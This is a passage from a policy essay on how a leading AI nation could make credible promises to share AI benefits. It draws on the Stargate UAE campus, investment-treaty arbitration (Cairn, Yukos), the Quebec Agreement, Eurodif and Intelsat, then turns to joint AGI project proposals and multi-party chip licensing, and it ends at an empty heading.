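The largest such project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, G42 leads the project. G42 is an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. It is building the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it.

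Little or none of this capacity was running by autumn 2026. The builder, G42 subsidiary Khazna, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and expected to hand over capacity before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), officials promised 500 megawatts by then. In late October, The National still expected 200 megawatts in 2026 but could not establish how far the work had progressed, and said everything beyond the first gigawatt existed only as plans.

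Even the finished campus might be too small to worry a dominant leader. Its five gigawatts would be 20 percent of American AI capacity if the total were 25 gigawatts, but the total will probably be much higher by the time the campus is complete.

The known conditions mostly bind the host country. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. Because the United States could freeze those investments, they serve as collateral for Emirati promises, not American ones. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement under which a fifth of the imported chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. An allocation of chips is weaker than a guaranteed share of their use, because it doesn't oblige anyone to provide software, repairs or replacements.

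The UAE would also bear much of the loss from acting on a breach. If it cut the power, OpenAI would lose computing capacity, but G42 would lose its customers, and so would the state-backed utilities, which are building a $980 million gas plant specifically for data centers. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, puts the cost of the campus at more than $30 billion, though Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. Funds in the region may also gain a direct financial interest in OpenAI's success. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that they are discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

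Microsoft's investments are closer to collateral, because an American company would bear more of the loss. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article, puts Microsoft's commitments in the UAE since 2023 at $15.2 billion, including more than $7.9 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure between 2026 and 2029.

The host's authority may extend beyond cutting off power. In November 2026 the UAE government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said that data centers must be secured as "sovereign assets". He wanted this protection to cover substations, cables and every supplier with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach to power* (2026). A host that supervised remote access could respond to a small breach of the benefit-sharing promise by restricting that access for a week, which would be easier to threaten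 than destroying the chips.

### Strikes, theft and seizure without a breach

The leader could lose its chips abroad even if it keeps its promises. After the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces warned in a video that Stargate UAE was also a possible target.

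Such an attack leaves the partners without collateral and costs the leader money. The agreement would have to specify who rebuilds the site and what the leader deposits in the meantime. It would be reasonable for the leader to insure against a missile strike, but not against the host seizing the chips after a default.

The measures that protect a site from outsiders can also weaken the host's control over it. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. The troops might help defend the data center against Iran, but they would also make Emirati officials more reluctant to seize it. Reuters reports that the UAE is considering underground buildings and air defenses, and will probably spread the later phases across several sites. The National points out that each site then needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling, and that splitting up the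 chips can slow large training runs.

Harack and colleagues recommend spreading sites over several countries to address a different danger, that a single host might threaten a shutdown to extract concessions. Spreading them would also mean that no host could do much harm alone. If four countries each held 5 percent of American capacity, one of them could set the United States back by less than a month, so all four would need to act.

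Theft is the danger most likely to stop the leader from agreeing. A host with physical access to the chips might copy the weights of the leader's best models, which could be worth far more than the hardware. Confidential computing, a set of chip features that hides code and data even from whoever operates the machine, gives some protection. But Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia didn't design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and that some of the security problems of such sites have no publicly known robust solutions. They also suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data. A wipe would protect the weights, but the leader would still lose the use of the chips, which are its collateral.

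The leader could instead keep its most valuable models at home and run older ones abroad. If it lost the foreign site, it would still have to drop some of its work or move it onto chips it needed for other work. The penalty would shrink only if the work it sent abroad hardly mattered.

### Would a host dare to act?

Harack and colleagues doubt that a neutral data center would give its host much diplomatic or military power. That lack of power is reassuring if the site only checks compliance, but a host that holds collateral needs to be able to hurt the leader and withstand the leader's response.

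The UAE would be a poor choice of host to enforce an American promise. It has no nuclear weapons, it hosts American troops, and it has given up its AI ties with the main alternative supplier. "We are not hedging," its ambassador to Washington said in May 2026, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). If the United States stopped sending Kenya the AI revenue it had promised, the UAE would have to risk its own chips, investments and protection to punish a breach that had not harmed it. It would have more reason to act if the promise had been made to the UAE itself, but then it would not be an impartial judge of whether the promise had been broken.

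China has the strength to refuse American demands, but the United States would be putting advanced chips within reach of the rival it wants to slow down. France or India might be a better compromise. Both have nuclear weapons, so even a very strong United States would hesitate to recover the chips by force, and the host could destroy them before American troops arrived. But the United States could respond by cutting off the host's access to American AI. If France hosted 20 percent of American capacity, it could set the United States back by about four months, but it might lose access to American AI for much longer.

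## What foreign investment shows about bargains after leverage shifts

A company that has built a mine or an oil field abroad can't move it, so the host country can change the terms once the company has spent its money. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain. In a benefit-sharing deal, a country that slows its AI program or supplies chips before receiving its share of the benefits runs the same risk with the leader in AI. Governments have tried for decades to protect foreign investors from this risk, and researchers have measured how well the protection works.

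### The obsolescing bargain

Before a mining company invests, the host country needs its money and skills, nobody knows how much ore is in the ground, and the company can still go elsewhere. The host therefore offers generous terms, such as low taxes. Once the mine is running, the risk has passed and the company is stuck, so the host has much less reason to keep those terms.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a mine that earns $300 million a year after running costs. The host government promises to take only $60 million a year in tax, which would leave the company with $2.4 billion over ten years. After the first year, the government raises its take to $290 million a year. The company stays, because $10 million a year is better than nothing. It collects $330 million over the ten years and loses two thirds of what it spent. A company that expects this won't build the mine, so the government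 won't collect any tax from it.

Suppose the United States is the leader and China pauses its largest training runs for two years in return for a later share of American AI revenue. When the payment is due, China can't get the two years back. Its position is worse than the mining company's in two ways. A host country usually stays about as strong as it was, while the United States may have grown much stronger. The host may also have a reason to treat the company well because it wants others to build more mines, but a dominant United States would have no further use for a Chinese pause.

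### How investment treaties respond

The company could sue in the host's own courts, but those courts may side with their government. States that sign investment treaties promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for seized property. If a state breaks the promise, the investor can bring a claim itself outside those courts, usually before three arbitrators. If they find a breach, they nearly always award money. *Compliance politics and international investment disputes* (Strain, Lie and colleagues, 2024) examined 260 disputes in which states had broken their treaty obligations. Tribunals had ordered some other remedy in only 19.

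Arbitrators can't enforce their own awards, so the system relies on courts in other countries. Many cases go through the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. ICSID (2024) explains that every member state must enforce the financial part of an award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts, which can't reopen the case. Other awards fall under the 1958 New York Convention, which allows courts to refuse enforcement on a few grounds, such as public policy.

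An investor can therefore look for the state's property in many countries at once, though some of it remains immune from seizure. The investor may be able to take a building the state uses commercially, but usually not an embassy, a warship or the central bank's reserves.

### India pays

The British company Cairn Energy found a large oil field in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2004. In 2012 India changed its tax law retroactively, and officials later used the change to demand more than $1 billion in tax on Cairn's 2006 reorganization. They seized Cairn's remaining shares in its former Indian subsidiary and sold most of them. In December 2020 a tribunal in The Hague ordered India to pay $1.2 billion plus interest and costs.

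Cairn then looked for Indian property it could claim. It asked a New York court to make Air India, which the government still owned, liable for the debt. A French court let it freeze about 20 Indian government properties in Paris. In August 2021 India repealed the retroactive tax and offered refunds, without interest, to companies that dropped their claims. Cairn accepted and, according to Strain and colleagues, confirmed in February 2022 that it had received $1.06 billion.

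The Paris properties were worth a small fraction of the debt, so the threat of losing them can't have been India's main reason for settling. India was probably more worried about its reputation with investors, and about Air India, which it was trying to sell that year.

### Russia does not

Yukos was Russia's largest private oil producer until the authorities arrested its owner, the Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and broke the company up in the mid-2000s. The state oil company Rosneft ended up with its main production unit. This was a political attack more than an ordinary obsolescing bargain, but the former shareholders could also bring investment treaty claims because they held their shares through companies outside Russia. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay three of these companies just over $50 billion. Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos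 Saga* describes the award as the largest in the history of investment treaty arbitration.

Russia spent more than a decade asking Dutch courts to set the awards aside, and finally lost in October 2025. The English enforcement case was on hold for eight years while the Dutch courts deliberated, according to WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026). On 2 March 2026 the High Court in London ruled that Russia could not escape enforcement by alleging that the company's owners had acquired it through bribery. The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) reports that the debt had grown to more than $65 billion by then. The shareholders had recovered about $1.9 million, or 3 cents for every $1,000 owed, largely by selling Russian vodka trademarks.

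The Yukos case was still in court in autumn 2026. In October, England's Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million as security while it appealed. The court saw a "real risk" that Russia would refuse to pay if it lost (Simson, 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In November, a federal court in Washington paused the American enforcement case over the objections of the former shareholders, saying they "face the same hardship, with or without a stay" (Dreid, 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*).

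European institutions have frozen Russian central bank assets worth more than three times the Yukos debt, but private creditors generally can't seize a central bank's reserves. So creditors may be able to seize very little even from a state with large foreign assets.

Delay also favors a debtor that is growing quickly. The Yukos debt has grown by only about 2 percent a year since 2014. An economy growing by 10 percent a year would have roughly tripled since then, making the debt much easier to pay and much less painful to leave unpaid. If AI made the leader's economy grow faster still, even a leader that expected to lose in court would want to prolong the case as much as possible. A benefit-sharing agreement could discourage delay by making interest on late payments rise with the leader's output.

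### How often states pay

India and Russia are extreme cases. The two largest counts of what happens after awards more generally give very different results, and much of the gap comes from how they treat missing information. ICSID reports that winners obtained satisfaction in 97 percent of damages awards whose outcome is known. Strain and colleagues found evidence of full or partial payment in 43 percent of the awards they studied.

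| | ICSID | Strain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 151 damages awards issued by the end of 2021 | 219 awards issued by the end of 2020, without those that were later annulled in full |
| Paid, settled or collected | 108 | 101 |
| Refused, or enforcement failed | 3 | 10 |
| Pending, not pursued or unknown | 40 | 108 |
| Success rate where the outcome is known | 97% | 91% |
| Success rate if none of the others pay | 72% | 46% |

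ICSID has fewer unknown cases because it asked winners directly when it could not find public information. But it also has an interest in showing that its system works, and it counted an award as satisfied whenever the winner said so, even if the state had paid only part of the award.

A state can settle with an investor for much less than the tribunal ordered. After Egypt cut off gas to a liquefied natural gas plant, a tribunal ordered it to pay the plant's investor, Unión Fenosa Gas, $2.01 billion. The company sought enforcement in the United States, the United Kingdom, Luxembourg, the British Virgin Islands and the Netherlands. In 2021 the two sides completed a settlement under which the plant restarted and its ownership changed, but Egypt paid the company nothing directly. Pakistan settled an $845 million award by releasing detained ships and ending other lawsuits. Mongolia got $10 million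 off an $80 million award.

Strain and colleagues conclude that an award often becomes a starting point for further bargaining instead of ending the dispute. That is a problem for an AI leader's partner, because the leader would be much stronger by then.

Payment also varies greatly between countries. Strain and colleagues found evidence that Argentina had paid 83 percent of the awards against it, compared with 12 percent for Venezuela and 5 percent for Spain. Spain, which is neither poor nor isolated, lost a series of cases after cutting subsidies for renewable energy. The European Commission has given it a political justification for not paying by treating payment to investors from other EU countries as illegal state aid. *Wolters Kluwer's Spain tops the ranking as the most non compliant state* reports that Spain still led a ranking of non-payers in 2024. A leader in AI could probably find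 a similar justification at home for keeping its money.

Large awards are the least likely to be paid. Strain and colleagues found that half of those above $1 billion were paid. City AM's *Governments owe $80bn in investor-state Arbitration losses* cites a consultancy's estimate that successful claims win an average of just over $250 million. A share of a dominant leader's AI revenue could be hundreds of times larger.

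Very small claims may not be worth collecting. ICSID found that the winner never sought enforcement in 30 percent of 80 cases where the tribunal had awarded only legal costs. A poor country owed a few million dollars might also decide that suing the leader would cost too much.

### Do treaties win investors over?

If treaties made a host's promises much more believable, companies should invest more in countries that sign them. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2021), in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies and found an effect small enough to be considered zero. They add that there may be a real effect that current methods are too imprecise to detect. Bellak (2015), in *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements*, also found no genuine effect after correcting for researchers' and journals' tendency to publish striking results.

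Other researchers argue that these averages hide differences between treaties. Desbordes's *A Granular Approach to the Effects of Bilateral Investment Treaties* finds a large positive effect for treaties that let investors take the state to arbitration. Walter's *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?* (2017) scores the dispute-settlement clauses of 1,676 treaties and finds that stronger clauses are associated with more investment. However, governments that accept strong clauses may also be more welcoming to investors in other ways.

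The effect of investment treaties may also depend on the type of investment. A consulting firm can leave a hostile country much more easily than a mining company can, so it needs a treaty less. Bauerle Danzman argues in *Contracting with Whom?* (2016) that treaties have the strongest effect where the obsolescing bargain is most severe. A country that gives up its own AI program is more like the mining company, so the average effect across industries may understate how much it would value outside enforcement.

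A weak average effect also doesn't prove that investors distrust the treaties. They may already have insurance or private contracts, or expect profits high enough to justify the risk. But the evidence gives China little reason to slow down just because the United States has signed a treaty with an arbitration clause.

### A debtor that needs nobody

*Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual explanations for why states pay arbitration awards to foreign investors: they fear losing future investment, and they fear that foreign courts will enforce the awards. It also cites several newer studies that question whether states comply as often as people assume. Both fears would be much weaker for a dominant AI power. If its own AI and factories could finance their expansion, it would not need foreign capital. It could also put its property abroad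 beyond the reach of those courts by selling it or bringing it home before the arbitrators ruled.

The United States has both weaknesses today, since it borrows heavily from foreigners and has a lot of property abroad. An award against it might therefore work while its lead was small. But most of the foreign property belongs to American companies, and courts usually won't make a company pay its government's debts. That is why Cairn had to argue that Air India was not separate from the Indian state. Partners would also lose the help of American courts, which creditors of other states often use.

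A state can also change its own law. In August 2026, Ukraine told an American appeals court that Ukrainian law prohibits it from paying a $173 million award to a large Russian oil company (Hanson, 2026, *Ukraine Says Tatneft Appeal Over $173M Stay Should Be Axed*). Ukraine has an obvious reason not to send money to a country that invaded it, but a leader with a much worse reason could pass a similar law.

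Investors also benefit from having a powerful government behind them. Lee and Johnston argue that a treaty reassures investors because it signals that a powerful country can compel the host to comply, and that treaties with rich and influential countries therefore work better. In 2012, for example, the United States suspended trade preferences for Argentina because it had not paid awards to two American companies. Argentina settled five outstanding awards the following year. If the United States were already dominant and refused to pay, no stronger country could pressure it in this way.

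Money may also be a poor substitute for what the leader promised. Under ICSID's rules, courts in other countries have to enforce only the financial part of an award. If the United States had promised China access to its best models, or a say in when it trains new ones, a London court could not make it provide either one. A tribunal could award damages instead, but it would struggle to put a price on the chance China gave up to take the lead itself.

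Arbitration would still be useful in an escrow, where the custodian already holds the leader's property and only needs a ruling that the leader has defaulted. The leader could also waive its immunity over particular assets abroad and agree to leave them there, but those assets would then be collateral too.

### Treaties that protect the leader

When the leader builds data centers abroad as collateral, it becomes the foreign investor. Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that governments can no longer easily renegotiate contracts with foreign investors, because treaties protect investors that refuse. That protection helps an oil company, but it makes the data centers weaker collateral, because the host is supposed to be able to seize them.

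Suppose the United States breaks its promise and the host seizes American chips worth $20 billion. The companies that own the chips bring a treaty claim and are awarded the full value. If there is a 70 percent chance that the host pays, the companies lose only $6 billion on average, apart from the disruption, and the host pays $14 billion on average for enforcing the promise. The host probably has property within reach of foreign courts and wants more investment, so it is easier to pressure into paying than a dominant United States would be.

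The American government could waive compensation in advance, but that might not be enough, because under most treaties companies bring the claims. The companies and their foreign subsidiaries would have to sign the waiver too. Otherwise an American company could own its data center through a Dutch subsidiary and claim under a Dutch treaty, much as the Yukos shareholders brought claims against Russia through companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man.

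## Jointly owned projects and infrastructure

A partner that has to sue for its share can collect only what a court can seize, so it might be safer owning part of the project from the start. Unlike a promise of later payment, joint ownership can benefit partners before the leader becomes dominant, by giving them shares, votes, jobs for their scientists, sites on their own territory and knowledge of how the technology works.

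Shares and votes give a partner little protection if the leader leaves and nobody can stop it. A partner that physically controls something the project needs can halt the work. Knowledge doesn't let a partner stop the leader, but it helps the partner continue alone. Britain learned these differences as a partner in the US-led atomic bomb project.

### Britain's share of the bomb

In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that an atomic bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. *Crucial?*, a history of the British contribution, describes how this strengthened Britain's position in talks with the Americans. But by 1943 the American project was far larger, and the United States was sharing less information with the British.

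Roosevelt and Churchill repaired the partnership that August. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials. Britain put off building its own plants and sent scientists to join the American project.

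The agreement gave Britain much less after the war. Churchill disclaimed any interest in the industrial and commercial uses of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair. Scientists working in the same field would exchange information fully, but the two governments would decide case by case what to share about large plants. So the United States, as the leading country, kept the right to decide later how much of the benefit to share.

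At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died seven months later, American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and the Secretary of War asked the British for a photocopy.

Britain used its right of consent once. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July 1945 the British representative told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Because Britain agreed, it is unknown whether a refusal would have stopped the United States.

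### What the written promises were worth

In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". The British then asked for help with reactors to produce plutonium. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Prime Minister Attlee answered that Britain had given up work on its own plants during the war and was entitled to the information now. Britain had already delivered its side of the bargain, much like a mining company that has already built its mine.

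In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, under which people who shared "restricted data", including civilian information, could face the death penalty (Brown, *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*). Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), so it had outlawed cooperation without knowing that a president had already promised it. Brien McMahon, the senator behind the Act, reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such law if McMahon had known of the agreement. Voters and legislators can't hold a government to a promise that it keeps secret from them.

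In January 1948 the three governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with an informal arrangement, and Britain lost its veto over the bomb. The governments agreed to keep exchanging information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett assured Congress that "we stand to learn more than we give" (Lovett 1948, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*).

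### Whether uranium gave Britain leverage

Britain did hold something the United States needed. In 1944 the two governments had set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium together, mainly from the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, also chaired the Trust. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), he put the Trust countries' share of output from the existing producers at 97 percent.

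All available ore went to the United States during the war, but from July 1946 the United States and Britain split new supplies equally. Britain had few plants that could use its half. By late 1947 it had about 3,200 tons in storage, while the American program was running short.

The uranium shortage led the United States to reopen talks at the end of 1947. Negotiations had collapsed in April 1946, and British appeals to the written promises had produced only a long exchange of telegrams. Four of the five objectives that Arneson lists for the new talks were about uranium.

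Britain got little in return. By Lovett's account, the British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship a single pound of the stockpile, but they gave the United States all of the Congo's output for two years and agreed to reduce their own stocks to what their plants needed. Lovett attributed the change to a frank warning that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production suffered.

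The Marshall Plan also gave the Americans leverage. Forrestal notes in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Senator Arthur Vandenberg would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the talks failed. The State Department did not want to make European aid conditional on uranium, but it hurried the talks to keep the issue out of the congressional aid debate.

Joint control of uranium therefore gave Britain some leverage that the promises had not. But Britain could use that leverage only by weakening the United States, which protected Britain and was about to pay for its recovery. A country that supplies an AI leader with chips could be in the same position. Britain's leverage was also temporary, since Lovett wanted the imports only until new methods made the United States less dependent on them.

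Britain's scientists had also gained experience that the United States could not take back. William Penney, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, later led the design of a British one. Britain tested it in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain qualified. That July the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, which is still in force.

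The United States resumed full cooperation once Britain had shown it could manage without American help. Britain had to pay for its own weapons program for more than a decade to get what Roosevelt had promised in 1944. The posts at Los Alamos probably shortened that time, but they helped less with the large plants that the Quebec Agreement had left to case-by-case decisions.

### Iran's tenth of a French plant

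In the mid-1970s, Iran bought an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, a company that France had set up with Italy, Spain and Belgium. Iran owned 40 percent of a French holding company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif. The Shah's government lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion toward Eurodif's uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin, in southern France, and Iran was supposed to receive 10 percent of the enriched uranium.

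The plant started production in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear program, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. Eurodif claimed damages for the cancelled orders, and French courts let it freeze the repayments that France owed Iran, so the loan that had bought Iran its stake became collateral for its partners. France began to repay the money in 1986, and the two governments reached a final settlement in 1991. Iran recovered about $1.6 billion including interest and kept its indirect shareholding, but never received any of the uranium.

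American prices had more than doubled since the loan, so Iran probably got back less than it had lent in real terms. Because Iran had broken its contracts too, the case is weak evidence about whether a leader will keep its word to a partner that keeps its own. It is better evidence about what a shareholding is worth when the machines are in another country. Iran had no part of the plant on its territory, no staff who could keep it running and too few votes to order a delivery, so France could withhold the uranium by not shipping it.

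### Why the United States gave up control of Intelsat

The United States kept a promise to share control of a satellite network. It had a large lead in communications satellites in 1964, when it founded the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members contributed capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology.

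Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat allocated votes according to members' use of the system. The United States had 60.1 percent of the votes at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed support from other members holding 12.5 percent. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so with their help the United States could then overrule all of Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

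These were interim rules, and the United States had agreed to negotiate permanent ones later. Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, it accepted a 40 percent cap on its share of the votes. COMSAT, an American company, handed over management of the system by 1979.

Intelsat is the best precedent for a leader that gives up control as promised, but according to Forethought, everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United States mainly wanted control early on, when the members would choose the type of satellite, and was willing to give some of it up later. A leader in AI, by contrast, may expect to be much stronger by the time the permanent rules are due to be set.

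Intelsat's partners also controlled parts of the system. The United States controlled the rockets, but an international call needs a ground station at each end, and other countries decided who could build one on their territory. The network also needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country. An AI system can do most of its work for its owner without such help from abroad.

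Intelsat's rule against price discrimination benefited poorer countries. When competition forced Intelsat to charge rich countries less, it had to charge poor countries less too. But after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court poor countries, and governments privatized Intelsat in 2001.

### Who would keep the AI?

Several proposals would apply joint ownership to advanced AI. In this section, the leader is the United States, and the main question is what the other participants would still have if it left.

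Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single, highly secure facility as the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. It would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and would share its benefits among all members, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. If the United States left, the models and chips would stay in Singapore, provided Singapore could resist American pressure. But each member would enforce the ban on outside development within its own borders, so the United States could let its companies resume development. Hausenloy and colleagues also say that the consortium would need to make early credible commitments that every nation could take part, so the proposal depends on some of the trust it is meant to create.

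*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop advanced AI or help poorer countries get access to it. The paper compares it to Gavi, which supplies vaccines, and to the international fuel bank for nuclear reactors. If the collaborative only bought access from American companies, those companies would keep all the models and chips. If it instead stored its own, as the fuel bank stores uranium, countries could still use them after the United States left, though the models would gradually become outdated. Ho and colleagues also warn that systems with dangerous uses may be hard to distribute widely.

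Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed plan, although its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would share 10 percent, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent.

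Suppose the project paid its owners $1 trillion in a year, and 180 countries with a combined 7.5 billion people shared the 10 percent. Half would be split equally among the countries and half in proportion to population. A country of 50 million people would then receive about $610 million, or $12 a person.

The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only governments' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two thirds, but it would still need five other founders to agree on major decisions.

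But enforcing the agreement is also a major decision. The other owners could cast at most 48 percent of the votes on the original count, so the United States could veto any penalty for its own breach. The founders would instead be protected by what they physically controlled. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and all of the founding governments would have access to kill switches for the data centers.

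The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have suggested that rival states could develop AI jointly to avoid a dangerous race. In a project between equals, the United States and China might each keep a full copy of the models, half of the chips and their own engineers. Either could leave with a working system, so China would hardly have to trust an American promise. Forethought describes a similar arrangement, in which both powers grow in proportion and respond to small breaches. Like payment in small steps, this arrangement fails if a single breach can be decisive.

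The table compares the four designs. The answers are inferences from how each project would work, except for the division of weights and chips in Forethought's plan.

| If the United States left | Model weights | Chips | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | In the neutral host country | In the neutral host country | Americans could go home and start again |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | With the companies, unless it stored its own | With the companies, unless it bought its own | Mostly with the companies |
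| Forethought's plan | In encrypted parts among the founders | Half in the United States | With the contractor, probably an American company |
| Equal project with China | A full copy in each country | Half in each country | Each country's own engineers |

In Forethought's plan, the American contractor's staff would still know how to retrain the model. If the last training run had used all of the project's chips for four months, the American half of the chips could repeat it in about eight, unless the kill switches disabled them. The United States might not even need to retrain the model, because a model must be in usable form wherever it runs, and someone could copy it there unless the hardware kept it hidden.

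The Dutch and the Japanese could refuse to supply more chip-making equipment, which would hurt the United States for as long as it had no substitute. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would have even more leverage, but the plan excludes it from the founders to make it easier for China to join. The founders would also renegotiate the whole arrangement within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 at the latest, and by then the United States might no longer need the other founders.

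### The costs of sharing the work

A joint project has more people who might leak its secrets. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who signed the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) as one of the committee's secretaries, was a Soviet spy. So was Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, who gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Americans at Los Alamos also spied for the Soviet Union, so a purely national project would not have been safe either, but the partnership gave Soviet intelligence more sources.

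Hausenloy and colleagues would limit such leaks by restricting each scientist to part of the work. Under their plan, many countries could join the ban on outside development, but few would take part in the most advanced research. These restrictions are sensible for security, but they would deprive most partners of the kind of knowledge that helped Britain after 1946. If British engineers in a joint AI project saw only the safety tests, they could not rebuild the model if the United States left. To make the project credible, the leader would have to let its partners learn every stage of the work, including the stages it most wants to keep secret.

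The effect on speed is less clear. Forethought expects more bureaucracy than in a purely American project, but also more money, talent and chips. It suggests training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project would be far enough ahead of outsiders to slow down at dangerous moments. Those resources could also increase the United States' advantage over its partners. If it left just after the largest run, the partners would have helped fund the American dominance they feared.

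Both the consortium and Forethought's plan would also stop members from training frontier models on their own. This would reduce racing but remove the kind of independent program that helped Britain regain American cooperation in 1958. A partner could ask to keep a smaller program, with enough chips and trained staff to expand it if the leader left. The leader would have to accept that its partner could also use that program to race.

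## Shared keys to chips and training runs

A partner with no AI program of its own could still pressure the leader if the leader's computers needed the partner's permission to run. The leader, again the United States, would use AI chips that stop working unless several countries regularly approve their use. If it broke its promise to share the benefits, the other countries would withhold their approval. The chips could stay in American data centers, and nobody would have to seize them.

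### How a chip can require permission

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers. The signer keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it. A manufacturer can build a public key into a chip and design the chip so that it works only with a signed license.

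*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licenses to temporary passwords. Each allows a certain amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another license. The chip can check a license, including any expiry date, without contacting anyone. But as *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out, whoever holds the signing key is the real authority. If the United States held it alone, it would license itself.

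A threshold signature splits the private key among several holders. In a simple version of this splitting, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine the line, so two people who each know one point can find the secret together, but either alone learns nothing about it. Four points determine a cubic curve, so with a cubic, five people can each hold a point and any four can find the secret. In a threshold signature, the holders use their shares to sign jointly without ever reassembling the key. They also have to create the key jointly, because a country that made it alone and handed out the shares could keep a copy.

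*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a simpler method for approving changes to a chip's rules. The chip stores every holder's public key and counts valid signatures from different holders until it has enough. Everyone can see who approved, but replacing a holder means updating every chip. With a threshold signature, the holders can issue new shares without updating the chips.

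### One training run from request to renewal

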